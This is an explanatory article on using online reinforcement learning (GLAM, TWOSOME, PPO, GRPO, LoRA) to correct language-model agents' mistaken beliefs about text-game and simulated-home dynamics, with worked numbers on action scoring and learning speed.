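# Online reinforcement learning to ground language-model agents in environment dynamics

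## What language models get wrong about an environment, and what grounding means

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. The program describes a situation to the model in words, the model picks an action, the environment carries it out, and the program describes what has changed. The model's training text gives it a lot of knowledge about things like kitchens, doors and tools, but some of that knowledge is wrong for the agent's environment. Online reinforcement learning is one way to correct it. The agent tries a task many times, and the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well each attempt went. A training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the actions behind the better attempts more likely. Much of the research uses text games and simulated homes, where failure does little harm and the experimenter knows the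 rules exactly.

*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a cooking game. The order is for a tomato and lettuce salad, and the kitchen stocks a tomato, a lettuce and an onion. A language model may keep trying to fetch cucumber and pepper, which the game does not contain. It may also keep trying to put the lettuce on a cutting board that already holds the tomato, although in this game a board holds only one item at a time.

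These are illustrations of what a model may do, not counts from actual play. The paper's appendix does print the probabilities that LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, gave to each action before any training in the game. With the lettuce in hand, the model put 20% on the occupied board and 22% on the free one. That looks like the cutting-board error caught in the act, but the prompt did not mention that the tomato was lying on the first board, so the model had no way to tell the boards apart. A better example comes from a simpler order, for tomato alone. The agent was holding a bowl of chopped tomato, which is exactly the dish the order called for, and the model put 15% on serving it and 41% on setting the bowl down on the cutting board. (The prompt ended with the words "you should first", which may have pushed it that way.)

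Those percentages are action beliefs, the probabilities the model gives to each action in a situation. An outcome belief is what the model predicts will happen after a given action. In both cases, "belief" is shorthand for probabilities that one can read off or elicit from the model. Reaching for cucumber reflects a bad action belief, and Tan and colleagues remove it without teaching the model anything, by letting it choose only from actions that the game accepts. The cutting-board error is a bad outcome belief, because putting lettuce on the board is a valid action but the model wrongly predicts that the board will then have two vegetables on it.

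Action beliefs and outcome beliefs can change separately. Training might reduce the probability of choosing the occupied board to nearly zero, yet the model, if asked what would happen there, might still describe lettuce and tomato side by side. A model may also predict correctly that the lettuce can't be placed on the occupied board and still keep choosing that board.

A model's belief can be false about the world, or it can be true in general but false in a particular environment. A model that expected a refrigerator to wash an apple would be wrong nearly everywhere. Both kitchen errors are of the second kind, since salads often contain cucumber and real cutting boards hold several vegetables. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) deliberately built an extreme case in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. In one version of their grid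 world, the command "turn left" rotates the agent to the right and "turn right" rotates it to the left, so any competent reader of English starts out wrong. The distinction matters because correcting a false belief about refrigerators helps a model in every kitchen, while a model that learns the reversed commands too thoroughly may turn the wrong way in the next environment.

Carta and colleagues give three reasons why training on text leaves such errors in place. First, the training objective is to predict the next word, which does not directly reward solving a problem in an environment. A sentence that puts lettuce beside tomato on a board is a good prediction even if a particular game doesn't allow it. Second, the model cannot intervene. Text contains what people did and thought worth writing down, but to find out that a board takes only one item, somebody has to try putting down a second.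 Third, the model does not learn from data produced by its own actions, so it cannot learn from the mistakes it would make.

Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) started from the gap between describing and doing in *ScienceWorld*, a text simulation of elementary-school science. Models of that time could easily state the conductivity of a known material but struggled to run an experiment to find the conductivity of an unknown one. In the simulation, this means finding the object, carrying it to a workshop, wiring it terminal by terminal into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, and checking whether the bulb lights. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, and a stronger model presumably has fewer false beliefs about the world at large, but it still can't learn from general text how many vegetables a board holds in one particular game.

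Writing the rule into the prompt is easy, and where it works there is little reason to train the model. But it works only for rules that somebody already knows and has thought to state. Tan and colleagues also remark that most models of their time, particularly those with fewer than 65 billion parameters, did not exactly follow even explicit restrictions on actions.

### Functional grounding

In the study of language, grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. Carta and colleagues call a system functionally grounded when the way it handles symbols internally lets it model, predict and control what happens outside it, both physically and socially. They argue that this is possible only if the environment's dynamics constrain how the system handles those symbols. The dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows a given action in a given state.

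The older notion of direct grounding links a word to a perception, such as "tomato" to the pixel patterns that show one. A model with that link can still be wrong about the cutting board. An agent in a text game can be functionally grounded even though it never receives pixels.

Under this definition, grounding is relative to a particular environment, which may be the physical world or a computer game with its own rules. A model could therefore be well grounded in the cooking game but badly grounded in a real kitchen.

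The definition includes both prediction and control, which require different evidence. Carta and colleagues mainly measured how often their agent completed its tasks, and they also tracked the probabilities of its actions on eleven fixed prompts during training. Task success is evidence of control, and the action probabilities are again action beliefs. If an agent stops putting lettuce on a full board, success rates alone cannot show whether it has a correct expectation about full boards or whether training has just made that choice unlikely.

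### The loop of observation, action and reward

*State2State* (2026), a paper on training agents with data from their environments, includes a prompt template for ScienceWorld that shows what the model receives at each step. The prompt gives the task, the number of steps so far, the most recent observations and the actions that followed them, the current observation, and the permitted actions with a short explanation of each ("open a container", "activate a device"). The model reasons and names an action. The simulator then computes the result and returns a new description, and the program fills in the template again.

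Carta and colleagues write such an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process with goals:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{O}, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, where a state is the full condition of the environment, including whatever the agent cannot see. $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, and the actions in $\mathcal{A}$, the goals in $\mathcal{G}$ and the observations are all strings of words from it. The transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$ describes the environment's dynamics by mapping a state and an action to the next state. If chance plays a part, $\mathcal{T}$ instead gives a probability for each possible next state. The reward function $\mathcal{R}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{G} \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a number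 to an action in a state, given the goal. The observation function $\mathcal{O}$ turns a state into the text that the agent reads, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. "Partially observable" means that the agent reads a description of only part of the state. In the cooking game, the kitchen is a 7-by-7 grid and the agent observes the 5-by-5 square around itself. In a simulated home, it may see only the room it is in. Because the agent's view is limited, prompts include some history. Carta and colleagues include the last three observations and the last two actions.

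A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When a language model plays that part, its policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, g)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ and goal $g$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Reinforcement learning looks for weights that make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t, g)\Big]$$

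Tan and colleagues used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ for the cooking game, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. This gives the agent some incentive to reach rewards sooner.

In this notation, the action belief is $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, g)$. The outcome belief would be a separate distribution, $p_\theta(o' \mid o, a)$, the model's estimate of the next observation $o'$ after an action. The sum above does not include it. Training on reward directly changes the agent's actions, and any change in its predictions is a side effect. This is the formal reason to doubt that better play implies better understanding of the dynamics, but it does not prove that the side effect is small.

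The reward can also provide little information about a particular mistake. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until success, failure or a limit on steps. In the cooking game of Tan and colleagues, an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The agent earns 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for delivering the right dish, loses 0.1 for delivering a wrong item, and loses 0.001 at every step. There is no specific penalty for trying to use a full cutting board, so the agent only wastes time. It has to learn the correction from many episodes in which using the free board helped it finish sooner or finish at all. In Tan and colleagues' simulated home, the agent gets 1 for completing the task and nothing otherwise.

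Observations do not always give an agent the knowledge it lacks. In *ALFWorld*, a household game (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a failed command produces only the words "Nothing happens", whether the agent misspelled the object or attempted something impossible. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent that always takes its top choice tends to repeat the same failed command.

Training is online when the episodes come from the current model. The model acts, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adjusts its weights, and the adjusted model produces the next batch of episodes. Offline training uses a fixed collection of episodes from another source. The simplest offline method is behavioural cloning, in which the model learns to reproduce an expert's actions. The source of the episodes matters a good deal for correcting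 beliefs. An expert cook never puts lettuce on a full board, so the expert's episodes never show what happens next. An agent that holds the false belief will act on it, and its own episodes will include the result.

Reinforcement learning is also used to train chat assistants on human preferences, but Carta and colleagues point out that the "next state" there is just the text so far plus one more word, and the reward comes from a model of what people like. Neither involves an outside world whose rules the language model could be wrong about.

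### Where researchers test it

The environments common in this research differ in how much a model can carry over from ordinary text. ALFWorld is a text version of simulated household chores, with six types of task. The agent finds an object, in most cases cleans, heats, cools or otherwise uses it, and puts it in a designated place. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives a typical instruction, to put a pillow in an armchair, and lists ten commands such as "go to", "open" and "heat". The tasks are more or less designed so that common sense helps. Shridhar and colleagues mention that apples are usually in the kitchen, that things are washed in a sink rather than a refrigerator, and that it is better to wash an apple before slicing it.

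VirtualHome places a humanoid figure in a furnished home with a larger set of objects. In one of the tasks that Tan and colleagues built there, the agent has to watch television with milk and chips at hand. If both its hands are full, it must put something down before it can switch the television on. The other task is to heat a pancake, and it counts as complete once the pancake is in the microwave and the door is shut, without the agent having to press a button. Even a simulated home has conventions that a model could not have learned from text about homes.

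ScienceWorld mixes the two more evenly. It has ten locations and thirty tasks, and it simulates heat, simple circuits, chemical mixtures and the life stages of plants and animals. Much of what a school textbook says about these subjects holds there. But Wang and colleagues also gave every non-electrical object two electrical terminals, so an agent can wire a fork into a circuit by naming "terminal 1" on the fork.

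Overcooked is the cooking game from the opening example. Its recipes and the order of chopping and serving are familiar, but the limit of one item per board is a rule of the game. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent searches for a product that fits an instruction, chooses options and buys it. It has no household content, but its product descriptions are very ordinary text.

A model's prior knowledge helps less in the remaining environments. In BabyAI-Text, which Carta and colleagues adapted from an existing grid world, the agent moves through a room with six commands and reads lines such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". It has to learn that an object "1 step forward" is already within reach, that a key opens only a door of its own colour, and that the command for opening a door is "toggle". Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player moves boxes onto targets by pushing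 them and cannot pull them. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery in the usual version, so a step may carry the agent sideways, and a correct prediction has to give the probability of each outcome. TextCraft is a text version of the crafting system in the video game Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and combines them by recipe. The recipes were invented for the game, though a model's training data may include many of them in text about it.

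In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured part of this difference by computing the perplexity of each environment's state descriptions for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among at each point, so a lower number means more familiar text. Perplexity was 6.0 for ALFWorld and 11.7 for WebShop. It was 163.9 for Sokoban, although each cell of the board can take only seven values, so the model predicted the board far worse than random guessing among the seven would. FrozenLake, with six possible values per cell, had a perplexity of 187.1.

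Chen and colleagues treat this only as a measure of how familiar the text is, and that limit matters when interpreting later results. The model received Sokoban as rows of characters, with # for a wall and P for the player, and the prompt stated the rule about pushing. A model that fails there may have the rules right but be unable to read the board. In the cutting board example, the description is in plain English but the rule is missing. Both failures lower the success rate, and reward can reduce both, but only in the cutting board example is the model wrong about what an action does.

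Whether online reinforcement learning grounds a language model therefore depends on three things. The first is how much training corrects what the model gets wrong about the environment, and whether it corrects the model's predictions or only its choices. The second is how far the corrections extend to new objects, wordings, tasks and environments. ALFWorld tests part of this with 134 tasks set in rooms that never occur in training. The third is how much general knowledge, or skill elsewhere, the model loses as training fits it to the rules of one small environment.

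## How a language model chooses actions and how reward changes it

Reward can only strengthen actions that the agent sometimes takes, so training has to start from a probability for each action. A language model directly provides probabilities only for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers either score a fixed list of actions token by token or let the model generate any action as text. This choice affects both training and what "action belief" means.

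### Scoring the permitted actions

Carta and colleagues call their method GLAM, for Grounded Language Models. At each step, a program appends each of the grid world's six commands to the prompt in turn and reads off the probability of each of the command's tokens. Their product is the probability that the model would continue the prompt $p$ with exactly that command:

$$P_{\text{LM}}(a \mid p) = \prod_{j=1}^{|a|} P_{\text{LM}}(w_j \mid p, w_{<j})$$

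Here $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of action $a$. The six products add up to less than 1, because the model could also continue the prompt in countless other ways. GLAM therefore applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities with a sum of 1, to the logarithms of the products:

$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid p) = \frac{\exp\big(\log P_{\text{LM}}(a_i \mid p)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\log P_{\text{LM}}(a_k \mid p)\big)}$$

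The exponential undoes the logarithm, so this divides each product by the sum of all six. The program then draws an action at random from the resulting distribution, so even an action with a 5% probability is sometimes tried.

An agent of this kind can choose only actions on the list, but the model has to process all of them at every step. Carta and colleagues ran 32 copies of the grid world in parallel, each with six actions, so a single step in all of them took 32 × 6 = 192 passes through the model. At six passes per step, a training run of 1.5 million steps needs nine million passes just to choose actions. Although their model, Flan-T5, had only 780 million parameters, they spread the work over four copies of it on eight A100 graphics processors. Tan and colleagues score up to 17 actions per step in VirtualHome, and they concede that training a small conventional network from scratch takes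 far less time and computation.

A design that needs less computation gives the model a new output layer with one output per action, so that one pass yields all six probabilities. Carta and colleagues also tried this on a simple navigation task, where the agent needed about 250,000 steps to outperform networks without pretraining. They suspect that the model's last layer encodes information in a form suited to predicting one of about 32,000 vocabulary items, and that the six untrained outputs first have to learn to use it. Scoring the words themselves lets the agent use the model's prior knowledge from the first step.

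### Actions of unequal length

Every token has a probability below 1, so each additional token makes the product smaller. Long actions therefore score lower than short ones even when they are the better choice. GLAM hardly suffers from this, since its commands are all one or two words long. Tan and colleagues use longer actions such as "put the tomato on the first cutting board" in their method, TWOSOME, and there the bias is serious. They correct it by dividing each action's log-probability by its number of words, $W_i$, before the softmax:

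$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid p) = \frac{\exp\big(\log P_{\text{LM}}(a_i \mid p) / W_i\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\log P_{\text{LM}}(a_k \mid p) / W_k\big)}$$

Suppose only two actions are available. "Pick up the tomato" has four words and a log-probability of -6.0, and "serve the dish" has three words and a log-probability of -5.1. Without normalization, the probability of picking up the tomato is $e^{-6.0} / (e^{-6.0} + e^{-5.1})$, or about 0.29. Word normalization divides each log-probability by the action's word count, which changes the scores to -1.5 and -1.7 and raises that probability to about 0.55.

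The bias can be much larger with real scores. The table below gives the probabilities that Tan and colleagues reported for untrained LLaMA-7B at one moment in the tomato and lettuce task. Both vegetables are chopped and on their boards, and the agent has just picked up a bowl. It should now put one of the vegetables in the bowl.

| Action | Words | Tokens | No normalization | Divided by tokens | Divided by words |
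|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| serve the dish | 3 | 4 | 90% | 13% | 11% |
| put the lettuce in the bowl | 6 | 8 | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| put the tomato in the bowl | 6 | 8 | 1% | 15% | 14% |
| put the bowl on the first cutting board | 8 | 9 | 2% | 19% | 23% |
| put the bowl on the second cutting board | 8 | 9 | 1% | 17% | 21% |
| take the empty bowl | 4 | 5 | 2% | 8% | 7% |

(The table omits two actions with little probability, putting the onion in the bowl and chopping nothing.)

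Without normalization, the agent would serve an empty bowl nine times out of ten. The two useful actions have a combined probability of about 6%, which word normalization raises to 31%. The untrained model's most likely action is now to put the bowl on a cutting board, which is still wrong, but the agent will try the useful actions often enough to learn from them.

Tan and colleagues also suggest how the bias could make training fail. An agent that holds a raw tomato and keeps choosing the short action "serve the dish" loses 0.1 reward each time. It may then learn to avoid the penalty by never picking up the tomato, which it needs to make the salad. They did not test this explanation separately, but their results are consistent with it. On two of four tasks, the version without normalization had a final average success rate of 67% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which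 is what two perfect runs and one total failure would give. Both normalized versions reached 100% on all four tasks.

Tan and colleagues prefer normalizing by words to normalizing by tokens because a model can split one word into several tokens. LLaMA splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first token gets a probability between 0 and 20%, depending on how suitable chopping looks, and the second then gets 90 to 99%, because hardly anything else could follow. Dividing by the number of tokens counts that nearly certain token as if it were a separate decision, which raises the average for any action with split words. Training with token normalization was slower in the two cooking tasks. However, word normalization doesn't always give the better starting point. When a raw tomato is on the board, chopping it is correct, but that action starts at 26% with word normalization and 32% with token normalization.

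Dividing scores by length also flattens the distribution between actions of equal length. At the start of the tomato and lettuce task, the unnormalized scores give a 74% probability to picking up the tomato and 11% to picking up the onion, which isn't in the recipe. Word normalization changes these to 30% and 19%, even though both actions have four words and there is no length bias to correct. The agent then explores more, but initially makes less use of the prior knowledge that was the reason for using a language model.

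An action belief therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. In the opening example, which used word normalization, the agent with a finished tomato salad gave 15% to serving it and 41% to setting it on the cutting board. Without normalization, the same model in the same situation gives 21% to serving, 20% to the cutting board and 58% to taking the bowl it already holds. Serving gets a low probability under both rules, but the rest is divided differently among the wrong actions.

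The wording of the prompt also shifts the starting policy. Tan and colleagues found that "pick up tomato", without the article, gives "tomato" an extremely low probability. They end each description with a phrase such as "you should", so that an action follows naturally, and they reword actions to suit the situation. For example, "pick up the tomato" becomes "put the tomato in the bowl" once the agent holds a bowl. They also mention the useful objects several times, because language models tend to repeat words already in the text. In the harder task, they wrote "take the empty bowl" instead of "take the bowl" to keep the agent from fetching the bowl too early. But the model gives "empty" a probability of about 0.1% after "take the", so without normalization the agent struggles to fetch the bowl even when it needs it.

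Several of these choices draw on the researchers' own knowledge of how to solve the task, so some of what looks like the model's prior knowledge in such an experiment comes from the prompt writer. Carta and colleagues used one plain template with little tuning and expected training to adapt the model to it.

### Writing the action freely

Many later agents write out an action instead of scoring a list of possible ones. In *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025), a system for training agents over several turns, the model writes some reasoning between one pair of markers and then an action between another. A program extracts the action and passes it to the environment. ReAct, a prompting method from 2023, had already combined written reasoning with actions, but without changing the model's weights. RAGEN uses reinforcement learning to train the model to produce both.

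The model now writes one response per step, however many actions exist. This also works in environments where nobody could list all the actions, such as a shopping site with a search box. But the model can again choose an invalid action, such as taking a cucumber that isn't in the kitchen, or write its answer in a form that the program can't read. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the reward for a badly formatted response. The agent therefore has to learn correct formatting from reward, which GLAM and TWOSOME guarantee by construction.

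Reasoning also makes the action belief harder to read. The probability of an action is now a sum over every piece of reasoning $z$ that the model might write before it:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o, g) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid o, g)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid o, g, z)$$

There are far too many possible texts to add up, so a researcher has to run the model repeatedly and count its choices.

Training treats the reasoning and the action as one output and gives both credit for the result. It therefore makes a false statement about the kitchen more likely if a successful action happens to follow it. Wang and colleagues observed reasoning that contradicted the state of the environment when the reward depended only on success. When reasoning did not clearly increase the reward, their models often stopped reasoning and named an action directly. Reasoning may still be worth keeping, since Liu, Guan and colleagues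 (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that it helps preserve performance in environments the model was not trained on.

### Updating the model with PPO

After the agent collects a batch of experience, the algorithm must determine which actions to credit, often from a single reward at the end of an episode. In the grid world of Carta and colleagues, an agent that succeeds after $N$ of at most $H$ steps receives a reward of $1 - 0.9N/H$ at the final step and 0 at every earlier step.

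PPO uses a value function $V$ for this, an estimate of how much discounted reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward. Carta and colleagues compute it with a value head, a small network on top of the language model with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and a single number as output. Tan and colleagues add a similar network, which they call the critic, to LLaMA-7B. The advantage of an action is the difference between the expected reward after taking it, $Q$, and the expected reward from that situation in general:

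$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The algorithm does not know $Q$ and has to estimate the advantage from experience. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

Carta and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, which blends this with estimates that look further ahead.

A mistake with no penalty of its own can still become less likely, as the cutting-board error shows with some invented numbers. Suppose the agent is holding a lettuce and the critic estimates the value of that state as 0.60. If the agent tries the occupied board, nothing changes and it receives the usual step reward of -0.001. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the advantage is $-0.001 + 0.99 \times 0.60 - 0.60$, or about -0.007. If it uses the free board and the value there is 0.65, the advantage is about +0.04. Training therefore makes the first choice less likely and the second more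 likely. This depends on the critic having learned that a lettuce on a board is worth more than a lettuce in the hand, which it can learn only from episodes that later produced a positive reward.

The update then raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers it for the others. Advantages from one batch are noisy, and one lucky episode may include several blunders. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, maximizing the plain objective would change the policy far too much in one go. PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one and clips the ratio:

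$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

Both GLAM and TWOSOME set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 15%, the objective stops growing in that round once the new probability reaches 18%. Getting from 15% to 90% takes about ten rounds, even if each round raises the probability by the full factor of 1.2. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If an action with a negative advantage has become 30% more likely, the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective still pushes the probability back down.

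Carta and colleagues collect 1,280 steps before each update and train on them four times. Tan and colleagues found that reusing data made training unstable, so they use each batch only once. Both add a small bonus for entropy, which is higher when the agent spreads its probability over several actions. Without some spread, the agent would stop trying alternatives.

The two methods also differ in whether errors in predicting future reward change the language model. In GLAM, Carta and colleagues train the model and its value head together, so these errors change the model's own weights. In TWOSOME, Tan and colleagues use them to update only the critic, which they discard after training. Predicting reward involves the consequences of acting, although it is not the same as predicting what the kitchen will look like. GLAM's value training therefore gives the language model some practice at predicting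 consequences, which only the critic gets in TWOSOME.

### Updating the model with GRPO

A critic takes memory and computation, and its estimates are uninformative at first and may stay inaccurate for a long time. GRPO doesn't use a critic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO's critic, or value function, is often another copy of the language model, and GRPO avoids the need for that copy but usually samples far more attempts at each prompt.

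Liu and colleagues set out the version for agents that act over many steps. The agent plays $N$ complete episodes of the same task, and each episode $i$ gets a total reward $R_i$. The advantage says how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

If one episode in a group of eight succeeds with a reward of 1 and the other seven fail with 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful episode gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failure gets about -0.38. If four had succeeded, each success would get +1 and each failure -1, so a rare success has a larger effect on the weights than a common one.

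If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no reward signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of training on mathematical proofs, describes one practical response, which is to store only the samples with a nonzero advantage and update the model when enough have accumulated. This avoids wasted updates, but an agent that never succeeds still has no successful samples to learn from.

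Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small penalty. Suppose all eight episodes fail and one also loses 0.1 for bad formatting. The formula gives that episode -2.65 and the other seven +0.38. The seven failed episodes therefore count as good ones, and the difference in formatting has as much weight as the difference between success and failure did before.

GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage. If the successful cook tried the occupied board three times, GRPO makes those attempts more likely, along with the other actions in the episode. The mistake becomes rarer only if, over many groups, it occurs more often in the failures than in the successes. A reward that falls with the number of steps helps, because episodes with wasted moves then score lower. PPO can single out one bad move within a good episode if its value estimates are accurate.

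The complete objective uses the same clipping as PPO and usually adds a penalty:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, typically the model before training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This preserves false beliefs as much as useful knowledge, because the penalty depends on how far the probabilities have moved, regardless of whether the change corrected an error.

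In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on small models, with 0.5 billion parameters for most tasks and 3 billion for WebShop. PPO did better in Sokoban and in Bandit, a one-move game with uncertain payoffs. GRPO did better in FrozenLake and in WebShop, where the model was already fairly good at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that the slippery ice in FrozenLake made the value of a position hard to estimate. These results agree with the argument about credit, but four environments and very small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

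Neither algorithm was reliable. In the simpler games, agents often improved at first and then collapsed into repeating the same phrases whatever the situation. Training only on starting positions with varied outcomes helped, and with PPO in FrozenLake, keeping the half with the most varied outcomes prevented the collapse.

### Low-rank adapters

Carta and colleagues update all the weights of their model. For larger models this takes a great deal of memory, because the usual optimizers keep two running averages for every weight they train. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the model uses

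$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$ but far fewer free numbers behind it. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a typical case with matrices 4,096 wide and a rank, the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$, of 8. A square matrix of that width has about 16.8 million weights, and its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

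Tan and colleagues train 4.2 million adapter weights on LLaMA-7B, about 0.06% of the model, and could run all their experiments on one graphics processor. The adapters add nothing at first, so the agent starts with exactly the original model's policy. The critic starts from random weights, so they train it with a higher learning rate than the adapters. They leave out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it would change the action probabilities that PPO compares.

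TWOSOME stores everything it learns about a kitchen in the adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, and one could keep a separate adapter for each environment. While the adapter is attached, however, it affects everything the model writes, including answers unrelated to cooking.

### What enters the loss

Training minimizes the loss, which here is the negative of the objective. The formula in Liu and colleagues sums over the agent's own actions, including any reasoning in them. Observations appear only as text that an action's probability depends on, so no term rewards the model for predicting them.

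Wang and colleagues are less clear about whether observation tokens are included. Their formula sums over all the tokens of an episode, and they describe the environment's parts as "jointly optimized" with the model's. But even if observation tokens were included, the advantage would multiply their terms too, so the model would learn to give more probability to what it read in successful episodes and less to what it read in failed ones, although both were equally true. Teaching it to predict observations accurately requires a separate loss that ignores whether the episode succeeded, and some later methods add one.

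## How much interaction it takes to correct a mistaken belief

Reward can strengthen only the actions an agent tries, so how much interaction it takes to correct a mistaken belief depends on how often the agent takes the right action despite that belief. A model that gives the right action a probability of 20% will usually find it within a few attempts, while one that gives it 0.1% may need a hundred times as much training or may never learn it.

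### The cost of an unlikely action

Suppose an agent has two actions, and the first earns a reward of 1 while the second earns nothing. The model has a logit for each action, which is its score before the softmax, and the softmax gives the first action a probability of $p$. A policy-gradient method multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. If the agent takes the first action, the gradient with respect to that action's logit is $1-p$. If it takes the second, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The expected gradient is therefore

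$$p \times (1-p) \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p(1-p).$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 at $p = 0.2$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. The second value is small almost entirely because of the factor $p$, which is how often the agent produces the experience it could learn from.

A low probability also takes longer to rise, because the gradient grows only as $p$ grows. The last column of the table gives the time an agent would need to reach $p = 0.5$ if it followed the expected gradient exactly in very small steps. For small $p$, this time is roughly proportional to $1/p$.

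| Initial probability of the right action | Expected gradient | Groups of eight with no success | Time to reach 50%, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 17% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 99% | 155 |

The third column applies to GRPO, where a group provides no signal if every attempt fails. The chance that all eight attempts fail is $(1-p)^8$. Penalizing the wrong action instead of rewarding the right one doesn't solve the problem. If the wrong action gets a reward of $-1$ and the right one gets $0$, the expected gradient is still $p(1-p)$, and a group of eight identical mistakes still provides no signal because the rewards are all equal.

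The errors in the cooking game are mild by this measure. LLaMA-7B assigned a 15% probability to serving the finished tomato salad, so the agent would have a 73% chance of serving it at least once in eight visits to that situation.

Long tasks are harder. If an episode succeeds only when the agent takes three unlikely actions, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance of success is 0.001. A model can therefore end up in the last row of the table without being badly wrong about any single action. If training raises each probability to 0.2, success becomes eight times as common, so learning in such tasks tends to be very slow at first and then fast. Rewarding partial progress helps because the agent can learn parts of the task separately. In the cooking game, the reward of 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient lets the agent learn the first part of the recipe before it has ever delivered a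 salad.

### When prior knowledge speeds up learning

Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5 on a random mix of grid-world tasks, including going to an object, picking one up, putting one beside another, doing two things in a set order, and unlocking a door. Its average success rate reached 0.8 after 250,000 steps and 0.9 after about 600,000. They also trained a copy of Flan-T5 that kept its word embeddings but started with all other weights random, and a network of about a million parameters that researchers often use for text games. Both were still below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps. An agent that received the grid as numbers instead of text almost reached 0.4.

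Before training, Flan-T5 completed 11% of the mixed tasks, while an agent choosing at random completed 15%. If each action were learned in isolation, as in the calculation above, the two should have learned at similar speeds. Pretraining must therefore have helped in another way, presumably by letting the model apply one lesson to many situations. A model that already relates "left" in a description to "left" in a command can learn from one episode with a green ball how to reach a red box. Size also mattered, since a version of Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters learned far less well than the one with 780 million.

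Prior knowledge also reduces the number of actions worth trying. In a navigation task where only three actions were useful, Carta and colleagues gave the agents three, six or nine actions. The longest list included "sleep", "do nothing" and "think". Flan-T5 learned equally well from all three lists, while the other agents got worse as the list grew. After 50,000 steps, Flan-T5's lead over the next best agent was close to zero with three actions and 0.35 with nine. Increasing the number of irrelevant objects from 4 to 16 reduced Flan-T5's success rate by 14%, compared with 38% for the agent that received numbers. These comparisons rest on two runs each.

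Carta and colleagues tracked eleven fixed prompts during training, which gives a rough idea of how long individual corrections took. On the two simplest navigation prompts, the correct action became dominant in fewer than 100 updates, or 128,000 steps. One of these comes closest to timing the correction of a single mistaken belief, because the model started with a high probability on a wrong action. In that prompt, the agent had just turned away from the ball it was supposed to reach.

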